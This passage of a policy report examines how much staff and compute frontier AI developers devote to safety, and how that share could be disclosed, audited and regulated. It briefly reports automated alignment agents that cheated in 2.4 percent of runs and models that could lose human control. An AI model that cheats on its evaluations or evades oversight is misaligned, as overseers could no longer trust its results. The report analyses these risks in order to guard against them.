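
contribution of safety staff = ln 4 ÷ ln 8 = 2/3

By the same calculation, uncertainty about the safety share of research compute accounts for about three quarters of the compute range. Developers would therefore help outsiders more by disclosing how much work counts as safety than by disclosing a more accurate total.

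The errors are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. If they are independent, combining them in the usual way narrows the ranges to about 3 to 15 percent of staff and 2 to 6 percent of compute.

The choice of definition and total can affect the estimate even more than missing data. Glass.ai's broad count for Anthropic is about three times the narrow count from 2025, so using the narrow definition would cut the low estimate from 2.5 percent to about 0.8 percent. If technical staff are a third of all employees and include everyone in safety, dividing by technical staff would raise the high estimate from 20 to 60 percent. Anthropic could remove this part of the uncertainty by stating its definition and its total.

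The same exercise barely narrows the range for OpenAI's compute. Research used about half of that compute in 2025, so we can be sure only that safety research's share that year was between zero and about 50 percent.

### Why headcount is losing its meaning

Staff counts are useful as long as people do most of the work. Running day and night, the roughly 30,000 AI agents on Anthropic's main internal platform would work about 5 million hours a week, compared with 160,000 for a staff of 4,000 working 40 hours each. An agent's hour may be worth much less than a person's, but even at a tenth of the value, the agents would do about three times as much work as the staff.

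The same change is under way at OpenAI. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that its researchers used coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that their use of agents was growing faster than that of other teams.

Kwa (2026), who works at METR, estimated how much coding agents increase each researcher's output. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of research, so total output rises by less, but a researcher's effective output still more than doubled in every economic model he tried. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusions. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity, according to The Decoder.

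If agents help some teams more than others, a share of staff no longer matches the share of work. Let *s* be the safety share of researchers, and let *u* be how many times AI multiplies a researcher's output, with separate values for safety and capabilities:

safety share of work = s · u(safety) ÷ [s · u(safety) + (1 − s) · u(capabilities)]

If 10 percent of researchers work on safety and the rest on capabilities, and AI multiplies safety researchers' output by 1.5 and capabilities researchers' output by 3, then safety's share of the work is 5.3 percent, even though its share of researchers is still 10 percent.

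Agents can do safety research too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe automated alignment researchers they built with Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten known problems, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see and build on one another's results.

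Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

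An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost $960, plus the chips for training, while paying people for the same 240 hours would cost $36,000. A staff count would miss the agents' work, and a compute count would include it only as a tiny amount next to a large training run. A company can now expand its safety research by assigning chips to it instead of hiring, so how it divides its compute increasingly determines how much of its work goes to safety.

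A company that counts agents' hours as safety work might report a large amount of safety labour and still be wrongly confident in its models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves vaguely defined tasks whose results are hard to check. Agents could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing problems with established benchmarks and keeping one benchmark hidden from the agents. They also checked 1,601 agent runs and excluded the 2.4 percent that involved cheating.

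Headcount therefore still matters for work that people have to do themselves, such as choosing questions and checking answers. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. A safety team with thousands of agents and five people to check their findings may produce less reliable knowledge than one would expect from its compute.

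### What companies could record

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. The table lists the six most relevant to how resources and progress divide between safety and capabilities. Sensitivity here means how much private or commercially valuable information a metric would reveal.

| Metric | What it records | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Separates safety from capabilities? |
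|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research tests | How well AI performs research tasks | High | Low | Yes, by type of task |
| Staff surveys | How much AI speeds up researchers' work | High | Low | Yes, by team |
| Time records | How researchers spend their hours | Moderate | Low to moderate | No |
| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Yes, by team |
| Compute use | Operations used for each activity | Moderate to high | High | No |
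| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | High | Moderate | No |

Comparing survey answers from safety and pre-training teams could supply the two values of *u* in the formula above, but those values would reflect staff perceptions. Time records from software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen could include the part-time safety work that staff lists miss. However, employees may object to the surveillance, and the software can't record someone thinking about a problem on the way home.

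Compute use would be the most informative metric for the safety share. But the proposed categories are stages of development, such as pre-training, experiments, evaluation and internal inference, and safety work can fall into several of them, so a company would also need to label its compute use by purpose. Chan and colleagues suggest using one classifier to tag the jobs that staff submit to the chips and another to tag the logs of AI agents. Anthropic has done something similar for its automation index, built from Slack messages and other internal work records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

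Because compute figures are sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect them confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. These totals would show whether the industry as a whole was maintaining safety's share, but not which companies were neglecting safety.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected a similar list of indicators at a workshop in July 2025, which Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe in *When AI Builds AI*. Two of the indicators are closely related to the safety share: how companies divide research spending between staff, agents, data and compute, and whom they hire and lay off. However, the report defines AI research and development as work that improves capabilities, so a company could publish both in full without revealing anything about safety. Toner and colleagues also warn that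 employment figures may react slowly, because agents could sideline researchers long before a company lays anyone off. In their summary, they mark neither indicator as especially easy to collect or especially valuable.

### Checking the labels with a sample

A company that labels its own compute can mislabel it, by accident or on purpose. An auditor would not need to inspect every job to find out. The auditor could draw jobs at random, giving each a chance of selection in proportion to the chip-hours it used, then read the code and the project plan and decide whether the job was for safety. If *p* is the true safety share and *n* is the number of jobs drawn:

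standard error = √(p · (1 − p) ÷ n)

If the true share is 6 percent and the auditor samples 1,000 jobs, the standard error is 0.75 percentage points, so the estimate would usually fall between 4.5 and 7.5 percent. At ten minutes a job, one person would need about four weeks to check the sample. Sampling 4,000 jobs would halve the margin of error.

The sample should include work that the company labelled as capabilities research, since small errors there matter a great deal. Suppose a company labels 6 percent of research compute as safety. The auditor finds that 20 percent of this was really capabilities work, and that 1 percent of the compute labelled as capabilities was really safety work. The corrected share is:

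6% × 0.8 + 94% × 0.01 = 5.7%

The two errors almost cancel, although one occurs at twenty times the rate of the other. An auditor who checked only the safety jobs would have reported 4.8 percent.

If the auditor picks the weeks to sample, the company also can't choose dates that favor it. Sampling won't reveal jobs that the company left out of its records, so the auditor needs an independent measure of how much compute the company used.

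### What chips and cloud providers can reveal

Cloud providers and on-chip monitoring can supply data on how developers use computing power. Gan, summarising earlier research, says that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Large training runs keep thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, while inference consists of many separate requests, so the two produce different patterns of activity. On-chip monitoring could also verify compliance with rules on large training runs.

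If suppliers' records show 50 percent more research chips than the company reported, a reported safety share of 6 percent could be as low as 4 percent. A company that rents from several providers would have to let the auditor see records from all of them. Google owns its data centres, so no outside provider could confirm the figures for Google DeepMind. Anthropic rents some of its chips from SpaceX, which is also a competitor and so not an ideal source for checking Anthropic's figures.

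Neither method reveals the purpose of an experiment. In Chen and colleagues' study, an agent might train a small model for half an hour to make it less deceptive. A product team could train the same model on the same chip for as long to make it better at coding, and the two jobs could look identical to the cloud provider. Knowing whether a job is training or inference isn't enough to identify its purpose either, because interpretability researchers and evaluators mostly run finished models, as do customers and the agents that write code for the next model.

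Even verification of chip use is still under development. IFP recommends that the US government and industry set up a consortium to build prototypes, hardware testbeds and one fully verifiable data centre. It also suggests prizes and public research programmes for the technology. For now, an auditor would have to rely mostly on invoices, contracts and the company's own logs.

### Could embedded evaluators check a compute share?

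Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what its employees have. Raj's *AI is now building AI* says their tasks would include verifying safety practices and monitoring key metrics. That access should be enough to check a compute share to within a percentage point or two if it covers the records of compute jobs and the evaluators choose the sample themselves. But many employees can't see other teams' projects, so employee-level access might not be enough.

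Earlier outside reviews relied on more limited access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined part of an Anthropic risk report, used material that included a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate where its conclusions depended on unpublished evidence. Reviews like this are a good way to test a company's reasoning, but a reviewer who works from the company's answers can't tell whether someone has mislabelled a tenth of the compute.

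Embedded evaluators would also need the right to publish their result if it differed from the company's. Anthropic invites them and can presumably end the arrangement, which gives them a reason to avoid conflict. Involving several organisations reduces this pressure a little, because the company would find it harder to dismiss them all without explanation.

Outside evaluators could not settle whether work such as automated oversight counts as safety, but they could report the share with and without it. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic believes other developers could reproduce its approach with their own data and have third parties validate the results. Even if evaluators confirmed that every figure was accurate, readers could not compare companies unless all of them used the same definition of safety work.

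## What must developers disclose about their safety resources?

None of the main laws and codes on frontier AI requires a developer to publish the share of its staff, compute or money that goes to safety. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest. Companies that sign it agree to give safety work appropriate resources and to describe some of them to a regulator.

A duty to have adequate safety resources differs from a duty to publish a figure for them. A company with a well-staffed safety team could have adequate resources without revealing the team's size, while one that reported using 0.5 percent of its compute for safety could meet a
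 duty to publish even if that was too little. To enforce a duty to have adequate resources, a regulator has to judge how much is enough. To enforce disclosure, it only has to define the figure and have someone check it.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code is a voluntary way to meet them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the Code's rules on severe risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control. Measure 8.2 requires a company's management to oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for these risks. These resources include staff, money, computing power and access to information, and must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". The Code sets no minimum, so a company that devotes 2 percent of its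 compute and one that devotes 10 percent could both call their share appropriate.

The rules for teams that test models are more specific. These teams must have adequate staff and engineering support, enough compute for long, parallel and repeated tests, and enough time. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests. The company has to describe these resources in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models. The description doesn't have to include numbers. It covers only evaluation teams, so a company could halve its interpretability researchers' compute without changing this part of the report.

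The AI Office can ask for records of key decisions about managing risk, which might include a decision on the safety budget. The public sees much less, because companies publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information.

Companies that don't follow the Code can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, 3 percent would be about $1 billion. But the fines are for breaking the Act, not the Code. Without a minimum for safety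 resources, it would also be hard to prove that a company's were inadequate.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and internal governance. Resources are not among the ten, so a company could describe its governance without revealing how many people work on safety.

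Two other provisions could still affect claims about the safety share. The first requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If the framework promised 5 percent of the developer's research compute to safety, giving less would break the law. The developer could lower the figure, but would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Companies can therefore make a pledge binding by putting it in their framework, but this also gives them a reason to leave numbers out.

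Second, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company might break this rule by inventing a compute figure for alignment research, but probably not by giving a false figure for content moderation, because catastrophic risk means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

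The penalties are small for companies of this size. An analysis for the California Legislature notes that amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, about what one safety researcher might cost a company per year.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing a core template, so New York's is unlikely to require disclosures about safety resources that the other two don't. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's law requires disclosures specific to automated AI research.

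*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an annual independent audit. The audits start in January 2028, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). LegiScan's summary of the final bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists much the same framework subjects as California's law, and resources are not among them.

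The audit could still reveal some facts about resources. In the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the rules. An auditor could reasonably conclude that a safety chief with three staff and no compute has little power. But another might look only at the chief's formal authority and not ask about staff or compute. The company would have to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report within 30 days.

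### Voluntary commitments

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to assign "sufficient resources" to keeping their safety commitments and to be open about how they carried them out, except where the information was risky or commercially sensitive. Again, the commitments do not specify an amount of resources.

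In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how far they had implemented the safety frameworks promised in Seoul. Google DeepMind said its framework was fully implemented, Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and OpenAI chose "in progress". The options concerned policies, processes and technical safeguards, so a company could choose the highest option even with a very small safety team.

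The Hiroshima process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, produced a code of conduct that encourages companies to prioritise safety research and investment in reducing risks. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, launched a voluntary framework for reporting on the code, and it publishes companies' answers. The OECD asks how each company advances research and investment in safety, but a company can answer by describing projects without giving any amounts. Since the questionnaire already covers the subject, the OECD could easily add questions about the amount of staff and compute devoted to safety.

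President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but does not specify how much compute should go to safety research.

| Instrument | Duty to have resources | Duty to report on resources | Who receives the report | Penalty |
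|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, "appropriate" | For evaluation teams, no number needed | AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | No explicit duty | No | – | Up to $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably none | Probably none | – | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois' SB 315 | No explicit duty | Possibly through the audit | State agencies, public in part | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
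| Seoul commitments | Yes, "sufficient" | General openness only | Public, or governments | None |
| Hiroshima reporting | No | Description of research and investment | Public, through the OECD | None |
| White House Accord | No compute set for safety research | No figure required | – | None |

### What securities law adds

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must disclose many facts that are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider them important. Safety spending of 1 to 5 percent of costs, the earlier estimate for Anthropic, may be too small to be material. It could still qualify if, for example, cutting it put the company's largest contracts at risk.

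In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an omission violates the part of the main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements only if it makes something else the company said misleading. A company that never mentions its safety share therefore runs little legal risk under this rule. A company could face a lawsuit, however, if it tells investors that it spends 6 percent of its research compute on safety while knowing that half of this is ordinary product testing. The rules for a share offering are stricter, because investors can sue the company over material errors in the offering document without proving that anyone intended to deceive them.

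Courts often dismiss lawsuits over vague statements, such as a claim to be deeply committed to safety, because a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on them. This gives lawyers a reason to prefer a phrase like "substantial investment" to a percentage. Promises about the future also have some protection if the company adds suitable warnings, but not in an initial public offering.

Securities rules are more useful for finding the total against which to measure safety resources. Listed companies must describe their workforce, including the number of employees, where this is material. A new accounting rule, ASU 2024-03, will also require them to show how much of each main expense is employee pay, starting with financial years that begin after 15 December 2026. If Anthropic's 2027 accounts show $4 billion of pay within research and development, and 190 safety staff cost $1 million each, safety staff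 would make up about 5 percent of research pay. The number of safety staff would have to come from another source, since Anthropic's filing contains no safety budget.

Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI each belong to a much larger corporate group, and these rules apply to the group as a whole. A safety budget is therefore even less likely to be material to Alphabet's investors than to Anthropic's.

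### Proposals for disclosure

Lifland has proposed regular, audited compute reports, as have Larsen and Dean. These reports would show roughly what share of compute goes to safety, because both proposals list safety research or other non-capabilities research separately.

IFP recommends that companies publish a wider range of figures on automated research. They would report changes in their number of human researchers, their use of AI for research, and how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people. They would also report how their compute is split between the first stage of training, later stages, other research and serving customers. Like the compute categories in the previous section, these categories don't separate safety from capabilities.

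IFP wants companies to publish this information voluntarily and opposes requiring it by law. It thinks mandatory public disclosure should focus on how companies manage risk, including their safety frameworks. But how many people and how much compute a company assigns to managing a risk are arguably part of how it manages that risk. If so, Congress could require figures on safety resources without requiring companies to reveal how they train their models.

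Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of IFP's report, that policies should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. This principle also supports a mandate, because under a voluntary system a company that publishes its safety share invites criticism that a silent competitor avoids. Voluntary requests have also produced little so far. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's survey, only Z.ai gave a headcount.

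The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, is a possible model for confidential reporting. It would require developers to periodically send the Department of Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. Congress could require those reports to include staff and compute figures. IFP also wants the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines for very rapid AI progress, including how to divide resources between capabilities research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. The center would find this difficult without knowing how companies divide their resources now.

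### Objections and replies

Companies may object that competitors could learn their plans from compute figures. This is a good reason to keep the amounts confidential, but a weaker reason to withhold the share devoted to safety. If a company reports that safety work used 6,000 chips and 6 percent of its research compute, anyone can calculate that it has 100,000 research chips. The 6 percent alone doesn't reveal this, and Anthropic has voluntarily published such a figure. IFP considers concerns about commercial sensitivity manageable, though it would keep some details of major technical breakthroughs private. State laws also let companies protect secrets. In California, a company can redact them from its published safety documents, but it generally has to explain why and must keep the full version for five years.

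Relabelling is a harder problem because, as Gan notes, safety research is hard to tell apart from capabilities research. A company should have to let auditors check a random sample of jobs and recalculate its previous figure whenever it changes a definition. If the earlier laboratory with 1,000 staff began to count human feedback as safety work, it would publish 7 percent under the old definition and 15 percent under the new one for the same quarter. Readers would then see that the increase came from the new definition and that no staff had changed jobs.

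The burden would fall on few companies. The chairs who drafted the EU's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, and many American start-ups fall below the $500 million revenue threshold. If labelling and auditing took ten people at $1 million each, the cost would be $10 million a year, or 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue for nine months of 2026.

Critics could also say that the definitions are too loose to support a figure as precise as 6.2 percent, and that an audited range, such as 5 to 7 percent, would be more accurate. But a company that reported a range as wide as "5 to 10 percent" could cut its share almost in half without changing its answer. A regulator with access to the exact figure could check for this.

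### A minimal disclosure form

The form below would cover a full calendar quarter so that a company could not choose a favourable week. The figures are for the invented company from the first section, which has 5,000 staff and 400,000 chips. The breakdown of its safety work and the figures for mixed work, monitoring and compute requests are new assumptions.

| Line | What to report | Example | Who sees it |
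|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All staff, in full-time equivalents | 5,000 | Public |
| 2 | Researchers and engineers | 1,500 | Public |
| 3 | People in line 2 who do narrow safety work | 50 (3.3%) | Public |
| 4 | People in line 2 who do middle safety work, including line 3 | 120 (8%) | Public |
| 5 | All compute used, in H100-equivalent chip-hours | About 870 million | Regulator |
| 6 | Research as a share of all compute | 40% | Public |
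| 7 | Narrow safety work as a share of research compute | 2–4% | Public range, exact figure to regulator |
| 8 | Middle safety work as a share of research compute, including line 7 | 4–6% | Public range, exact figure to regulator |
| 9 | Work that helps safety and capabilities equally, as a share of research compute | 4% | Public |
| 10 | Running monitors and filters, as a share of all compute | 3% | Public |
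| 11 | Share of safety teams' compute requests that the company met | 70% | Regulator |
| 12 | Changes in definitions, with the previous quarter recalculated | None | Public |

The form uses the narrow definition (keeping models under human control) and the middle definition (which adds misuse, evaluations and safeguards) from earlier, with two changes. Anything that serves safety and capabilities equally goes only in line 9. Running monitors and filters goes only in line 10, so that a growing customer base doesn't make safety research look larger.

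In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asks companies to count each person once, under their primary team. This prevents double counting but misses people who build safeguards within a product team. On the form, companies would instead count each person under the type of work that takes most of their time. They would count compute used by AI agents under the work the agents do, but would not count agents as staff.

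In the example, readers could multiply line 6 by the middle of the range in line 8 to find that safety research gets about 2 percent of all compute, but they could not work out how many chips the company has. The regulator could see from line 11 if a safety team kept asking for compute and not getting it, as reportedly happened at OpenAI. A team could inflate its requests to make the company look bad, so the auditor should check the requests against written project plans.

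The auditor would also check the job labels behind lines 7 to 9. If the true figure for line 8 is 5 percent, a sample of about 1,900 jobs would usually give an estimate within one percentage point, which is precise enough for the published range.

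## How large should the share be?

Proposed levels for the safety share run from 5 percent of a developer's compute to a third of its research and development budget, and most are judgements. Gan's economic model estimates what a larger share would achieve, but someone must first decide how dangerous AI is and how much customers should give up.

### The proposed levels

Gan reports that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called in *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This is a broad definition of safety work because it includes ethical use. The one-third figure is a judgement about priorities and was not derived from a model. A third of what Anthropic spent on research, development and administration in the first half of 2026 would be $3.8 billion, about eight times the earlier middle estimate of its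 safety spending.

*How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that the US government set two minimums for how companies use their compute. For example, companies would have to use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. The customer minimum would slow capabilities research while letting companies keep earning money.

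This would leave 5 percent of compute for capabilities research and 25 percent for safety, so safety would get 83 percent of research compute, far more than a third. The group chose the percentages by judgement and used its forecasting model only to estimate how much they would slow progress. The group would begin with a safety minimum of about 5 percent and raise it if the rules worked.

In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, Rodriguez and Cox list another possible split, with 80 percent of compute going to customers and 20 percent to research and development. This would limit research, but a company could comply without doing any safety research.

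IFP proposes the incentives described earlier to shift compute and talent once automated research passes a risk threshold, but it doesn't propose a percentage. A company could respond by using all of it to serve customers, which would not raise its safety share. The advantage of a threshold is that people who disagree about how fast automation will advance might still accept it, since sceptics don't expect it to be reached. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks.

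The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculated what society as a whole should spend. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth:

$10 million × 1% = $100,000 per person

That is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk arises within the next 20 years, it could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even when the model gives no weight to future generations.

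Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. By the same formula, avoiding that whole risk would have been worth $30,000 per person, or about a third of a year's GDP. The country gave up much less than that, though its measures removed only part of the risk.

Jones's percentages are shares of GDP, so they don't translate into a share for developers. American GDP is roughly $30 trillion, so 1 percent is $300 billion a year, about nine times Anthropic's annual operating costs at the early 2026 rate. Much of that money would have to go elsewhere, for example to universities, cyber defence or protection against engineered diseases.

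| Proposal | Level | Measured against | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | At least a third | Research and development budgets | Judgement |
| AI Futures Project | 5%, rising to about 25% | All compute | Judgement, with a model of the effect on capabilities |
| Kokotajlo | At most 20% for all research, no safety minimum | All compute | Judgement |
| IFP | No figure, a shift once risks pass a threshold | – | Judgement |
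| Jones | At least 1%, possibly 5% | GDP | Value of a life and an economic model |

### How Gan's model works

Gan models one laboratory during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at nearly all intellectual work. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. The laboratory gives 50 percent of its compute to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

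Capabilities research speeds up with the square root of its compute, and also as the models that help with it improve. Halving its share of the laboratory's compute delays the end of the period by 4.1 months. The delay would be 7.5 months if total compute were not growing.

The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its probability in any month depends on three quantities:

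monthly risk = (risk from operating models + risk from advancing them) × e^(−S)

Models in use have repeated chances to act against their developers' intentions, so the risk from operating them grows with the time spent at each level of capability. The risk from advancing them depends on how far capabilities rise, regardless of how quickly the laboratory proceeds. The stock of safety knowledge, *S*, starts at zero, and every 0.69 added to it halves all later risk.

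With a 5 percent share, safety research adds about 0.086 a month, enough to halve later risk every eight months. Tripling the share to 15 percent speeds up learning by only 37 percent, so the halving time drops to about six months. Adding up the monthly risks gives a total, *H*, and the chance of catastrophe over the whole period:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

Gan assumes that this is 75 percent at full speed. A regulator then tries to lower it within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value they would have received from AI services during the period, and no advance in capabilities may arrive more than 12 months late.

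If customers provide all the extra compute and the shares stay constant, safety can rise to 14.8 percent while customers drop to 35.2 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 58 percent. Customers lose more than a fifth of their compute but only 11.5 percent of the value, because Gan assumes that value also grows with the square root of compute:

1 − √(35.2 ÷ 45) = 11.5%

The 14.8 percent is therefore the share that the limit on customers' losses allows, not an ideal share. A higher limit would allow a larger share. The same formula gives the shares in the last two rows of the table below.

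| Value customers lose | Customers' share | Safety share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 5% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 35.2% | 14.8% | 58% |
| 34.5% | 19.3% | 30.7% | 41% |
| 69.1% | 4.3% | 45.7% | 31% |

The first ten percentage points added to the safety share lower the chance of catastrophe by 17 points, while the last 15 lower it by only 10.

Varying the share over time can lower the risk further without taking more from customers. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent halfway up the capability scale, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51 percent. Starting early helps because the knowledge gained reduces risk for the rest of the period, and because customers lose less when compute is moved to safety while the laboratory has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them. A much simpler schedule,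 with 25.8 percent for safety until models are 30 percent of the way up the scale and 5 percent after that, lowers the chance to 52 percent.

### When capabilities research should pay

Taking compute for safety work from capabilities research rather than from customers gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. In Gan's main case, this reduces total risk by 25 percent more for the same amount of compute. But it also delays better models and the end of capabilities research, when its chips become free for other uses.

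The better source of compute for extra safety research depends largely on how many of those chips customers could then use. If they could use 95 percent of all compute, they would lose a lot from the delay, so the extra compute should come from their share. If they could use only 45 percent, as before, some should come from capabilities research. In that case, the best constant split is 40.7 percent for capabilities, 14.3 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 55 percent and delays progress by little more than a month. The two sources are equally good when customers could use 63.5 percent.

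Several other conditions favour taking compute from capabilities research:

- The regulator accepts losses to customers above about 30 percent. Customers then have so little compute left that each further cut hurts them more.
- Capabilities research starts with more than 64 percent of all compute, so that losing one point slows it less.
- Most safety learning needs no dedicated compute, so extra time helps more than extra chips.
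- Extra compute quickly loses its value to customers.

The last condition is a choice about how to value AI services, and a different choice can reverse the result. If value grew with the fourth root of compute, the compute for safety work should come from capabilities research, even when customers could use every chip released from research. If value grew with the three-quarters power, it should come from the compute that serves customers, even when they could use none of the chips released from research.

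Anthropic may meet the second condition, and Gan concludes that it should free up extra compute for safety by slowing capabilities work. But Anthropic's accounts don't show exactly how much compute goes to research, so the true share could be below 64 percent.

### Uncertainty and spillover

A regulator may have to fix the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan examines this case with 13 versions of the model, which differ, for example, in how productive safety research is and whether its results still apply to stronger AI models. The regulator chooses one constant split for all 13 versions, and Gan compares its results with those of the best split available to someone who knew which version was true.

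In the ten versions without capability spillover, the regulator's uncertainty raises catastrophe risk by at most 0.28 percentage points. In the versions with spillover, safety compute advances capabilities a fifth as much as the same compute spent directly on them, and uncertainty raises the risk by up to 5.9 points at the usual limit on customers' losses. Spillover brings better models sooner, so customers lose less and the regulator could have set a larger safety share within that limit. Finding out whether spillover exists would eliminate the 5.9-point increase, but finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

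This conclusion depends on treating faster progress as a benefit to customers. The AI Futures Project wants to slow progress, so it would raise the safety minimum only once safety research seemed to contribute little to capabilities. Measuring this spillover matters under both approaches, but high spillover would favor a higher minimum under the first and a lower one under the second.

### The risk figures are assumptions

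The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain about how hard alignment is. In that example, a regime of risk limits lowers the chance of an AI takeover to 40 percent. Gan treats the 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period and uses it to calculate how productive safety research is. Gan acknowledges that this makes safety research productive in the model.

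| Assumed chance at full speed | With 14.8% for safety throughout | With the best early schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 58% | 51% |
| 25% | 16% | 14% |
| 10% | 6% | 5% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

In the model, the choice of starting risk changes how much the extra compute reduces risk, from 24 percentage points in the top row to about two in the bottom row. It doesn't change who should pay for that compute.

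The assumed productivity of safety research matters even more. If that research were a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe would be 98 percent at full speed and 97 percent with nearly three times the safety share. A regulator with a fixed limit on customers' losses would choose almost the same split in either case. But someone deciding whether customers should lose anything at all would need to know how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

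### The case against a fixed minimum

A company may not have enough good researchers or projects to use a larger share well. If OpenAI had devoted 25 percent of its compute to safety at the end of 2025, each of its roughly 200 safety staff would have had the equivalent of about 2,200 H100 chips. A team that has to use up that much compute may run large experiments and learn little from them.

Companies could instead donate the compute to outside non-profits, which the AI Futures Project would allow. AI agents could also run more of the experiments, though people would still have to check the results. A high minimum makes less sense if good ideas are scarcer than chips. There would then be a stronger case for slowing capabilities research, because that gives existing safety researchers more time.

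**A company could relabel capabilities research as safety research.** The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results of all work done with the safety compute, so that regulators needn't tell the two apart. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors.

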